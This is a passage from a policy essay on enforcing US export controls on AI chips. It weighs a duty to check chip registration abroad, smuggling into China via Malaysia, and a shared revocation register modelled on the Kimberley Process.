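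Independent dealers in used hardware depend less on NVIDIA, and some would ignore a US order, but they often sell to companies that have to comply. If the data centre in Frankfurt needed a signed result for every chip, the broker in Rotterdam would have to supply one or lose the sale. The duty on operators may therefore matter more abroad than the duty on sellers, even though it is harder to justify legally.

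The duty would have little effect on front companies or data centres in China. ZTE gave in because it still had a lawful supply of American parts to lose. A Chinese company that already has to buy its H100s from smugglers has no such supply, and the Chinese authorities could punish it for cooperating.

A duty to check might also backfire by lowering the price of revoked chips. Once a chip in Malaysia is on the register, no careful buyer there will take it, so its holder may sell it cheaply to someone in China who doesn't check. Quick reporting and an order to keep the chip where it is would reduce this risk, but only with the help of the Malaysian authorities, since BIS cannot seize a server in Johor by itself.

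### Would a shared register help?

The best argument for an agreement between countries is that local authorities can enforce a local duty. Malaysian prosecutors could fine a dealer that BIS cannot reach, and Malaysian customs could hold the dealer's servers. Governments that refuse to enforce another country's controls may be more willing to enforce rules they helped to write. An agreement would also make it harder for dealers to move their business to countries that don't require checks.

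A small group of countries could register most new chips. TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators in Taiwan, and companies there assemble many of the servers that hold them, so the United States and Taiwan alone could agree to register a large share of the world's supply before it reached a distributor. Countries could keep their own databases and connect them through a hub, as EU countries do for medicines.

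The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is a precedent for a trade system built on certificates. Member countries require a government certificate for each shipment of rough diamonds and may trade them only with other members. Nearly all diamond-producing countries joined, but members found it easier to agree on certificates than on what should make a diamond unacceptable. The scheme covers only diamonds that finance rebel movements, and Global Witness, a campaign group that helped found it, left in 2011 because it thought the scheme had failed to deal with abuses by governments.

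A chip register would also face disagreement between governments over the grounds for revocation. Every government would probably accept a revocation for theft or forged paperwork, but Malaysia might reject one issued because a local data centre had rented lawfully imported chips to a Chinese company without an American licence. If each country recognised only the grounds it agreed with, a chip could be unsaleable in the United States but still acceptable in Malaysia. A shared register would therefore have to record the reason for each revocation and the authority that issued it, and perhaps cover only a short list of agreed grounds.

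Sceptics can also argue that an agreement would add little to what the United States can already do. The EAR cover nearly every advanced chip wherever it goes, NVIDIA already issues the certificates, and BIS can blacklist dealers in any country. China, where most smuggled chips end up, would not join. Negotiations could take years, and the existing forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia. Giving more governments access to the data would also increase the risk of a leak.

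These objections are strong against a broad treaty but much weaker against sharing information with a few countries. Malaysia has enough legal power over chips that leave the country but too little information about who has them, and the United States could supply some of that information without a treaty. Under the November rule, BIS should also learn who is importing new chips into the five countries from licence applications and the reports on American companies. ECRA's confidentiality rule would limit what BIS could pass on, but a service could let Malaysian customs officers enter a serial number and see only whether the chip had been revoked for diversion, and by whom. That would reveal much less than the list of importers that Johari requested.
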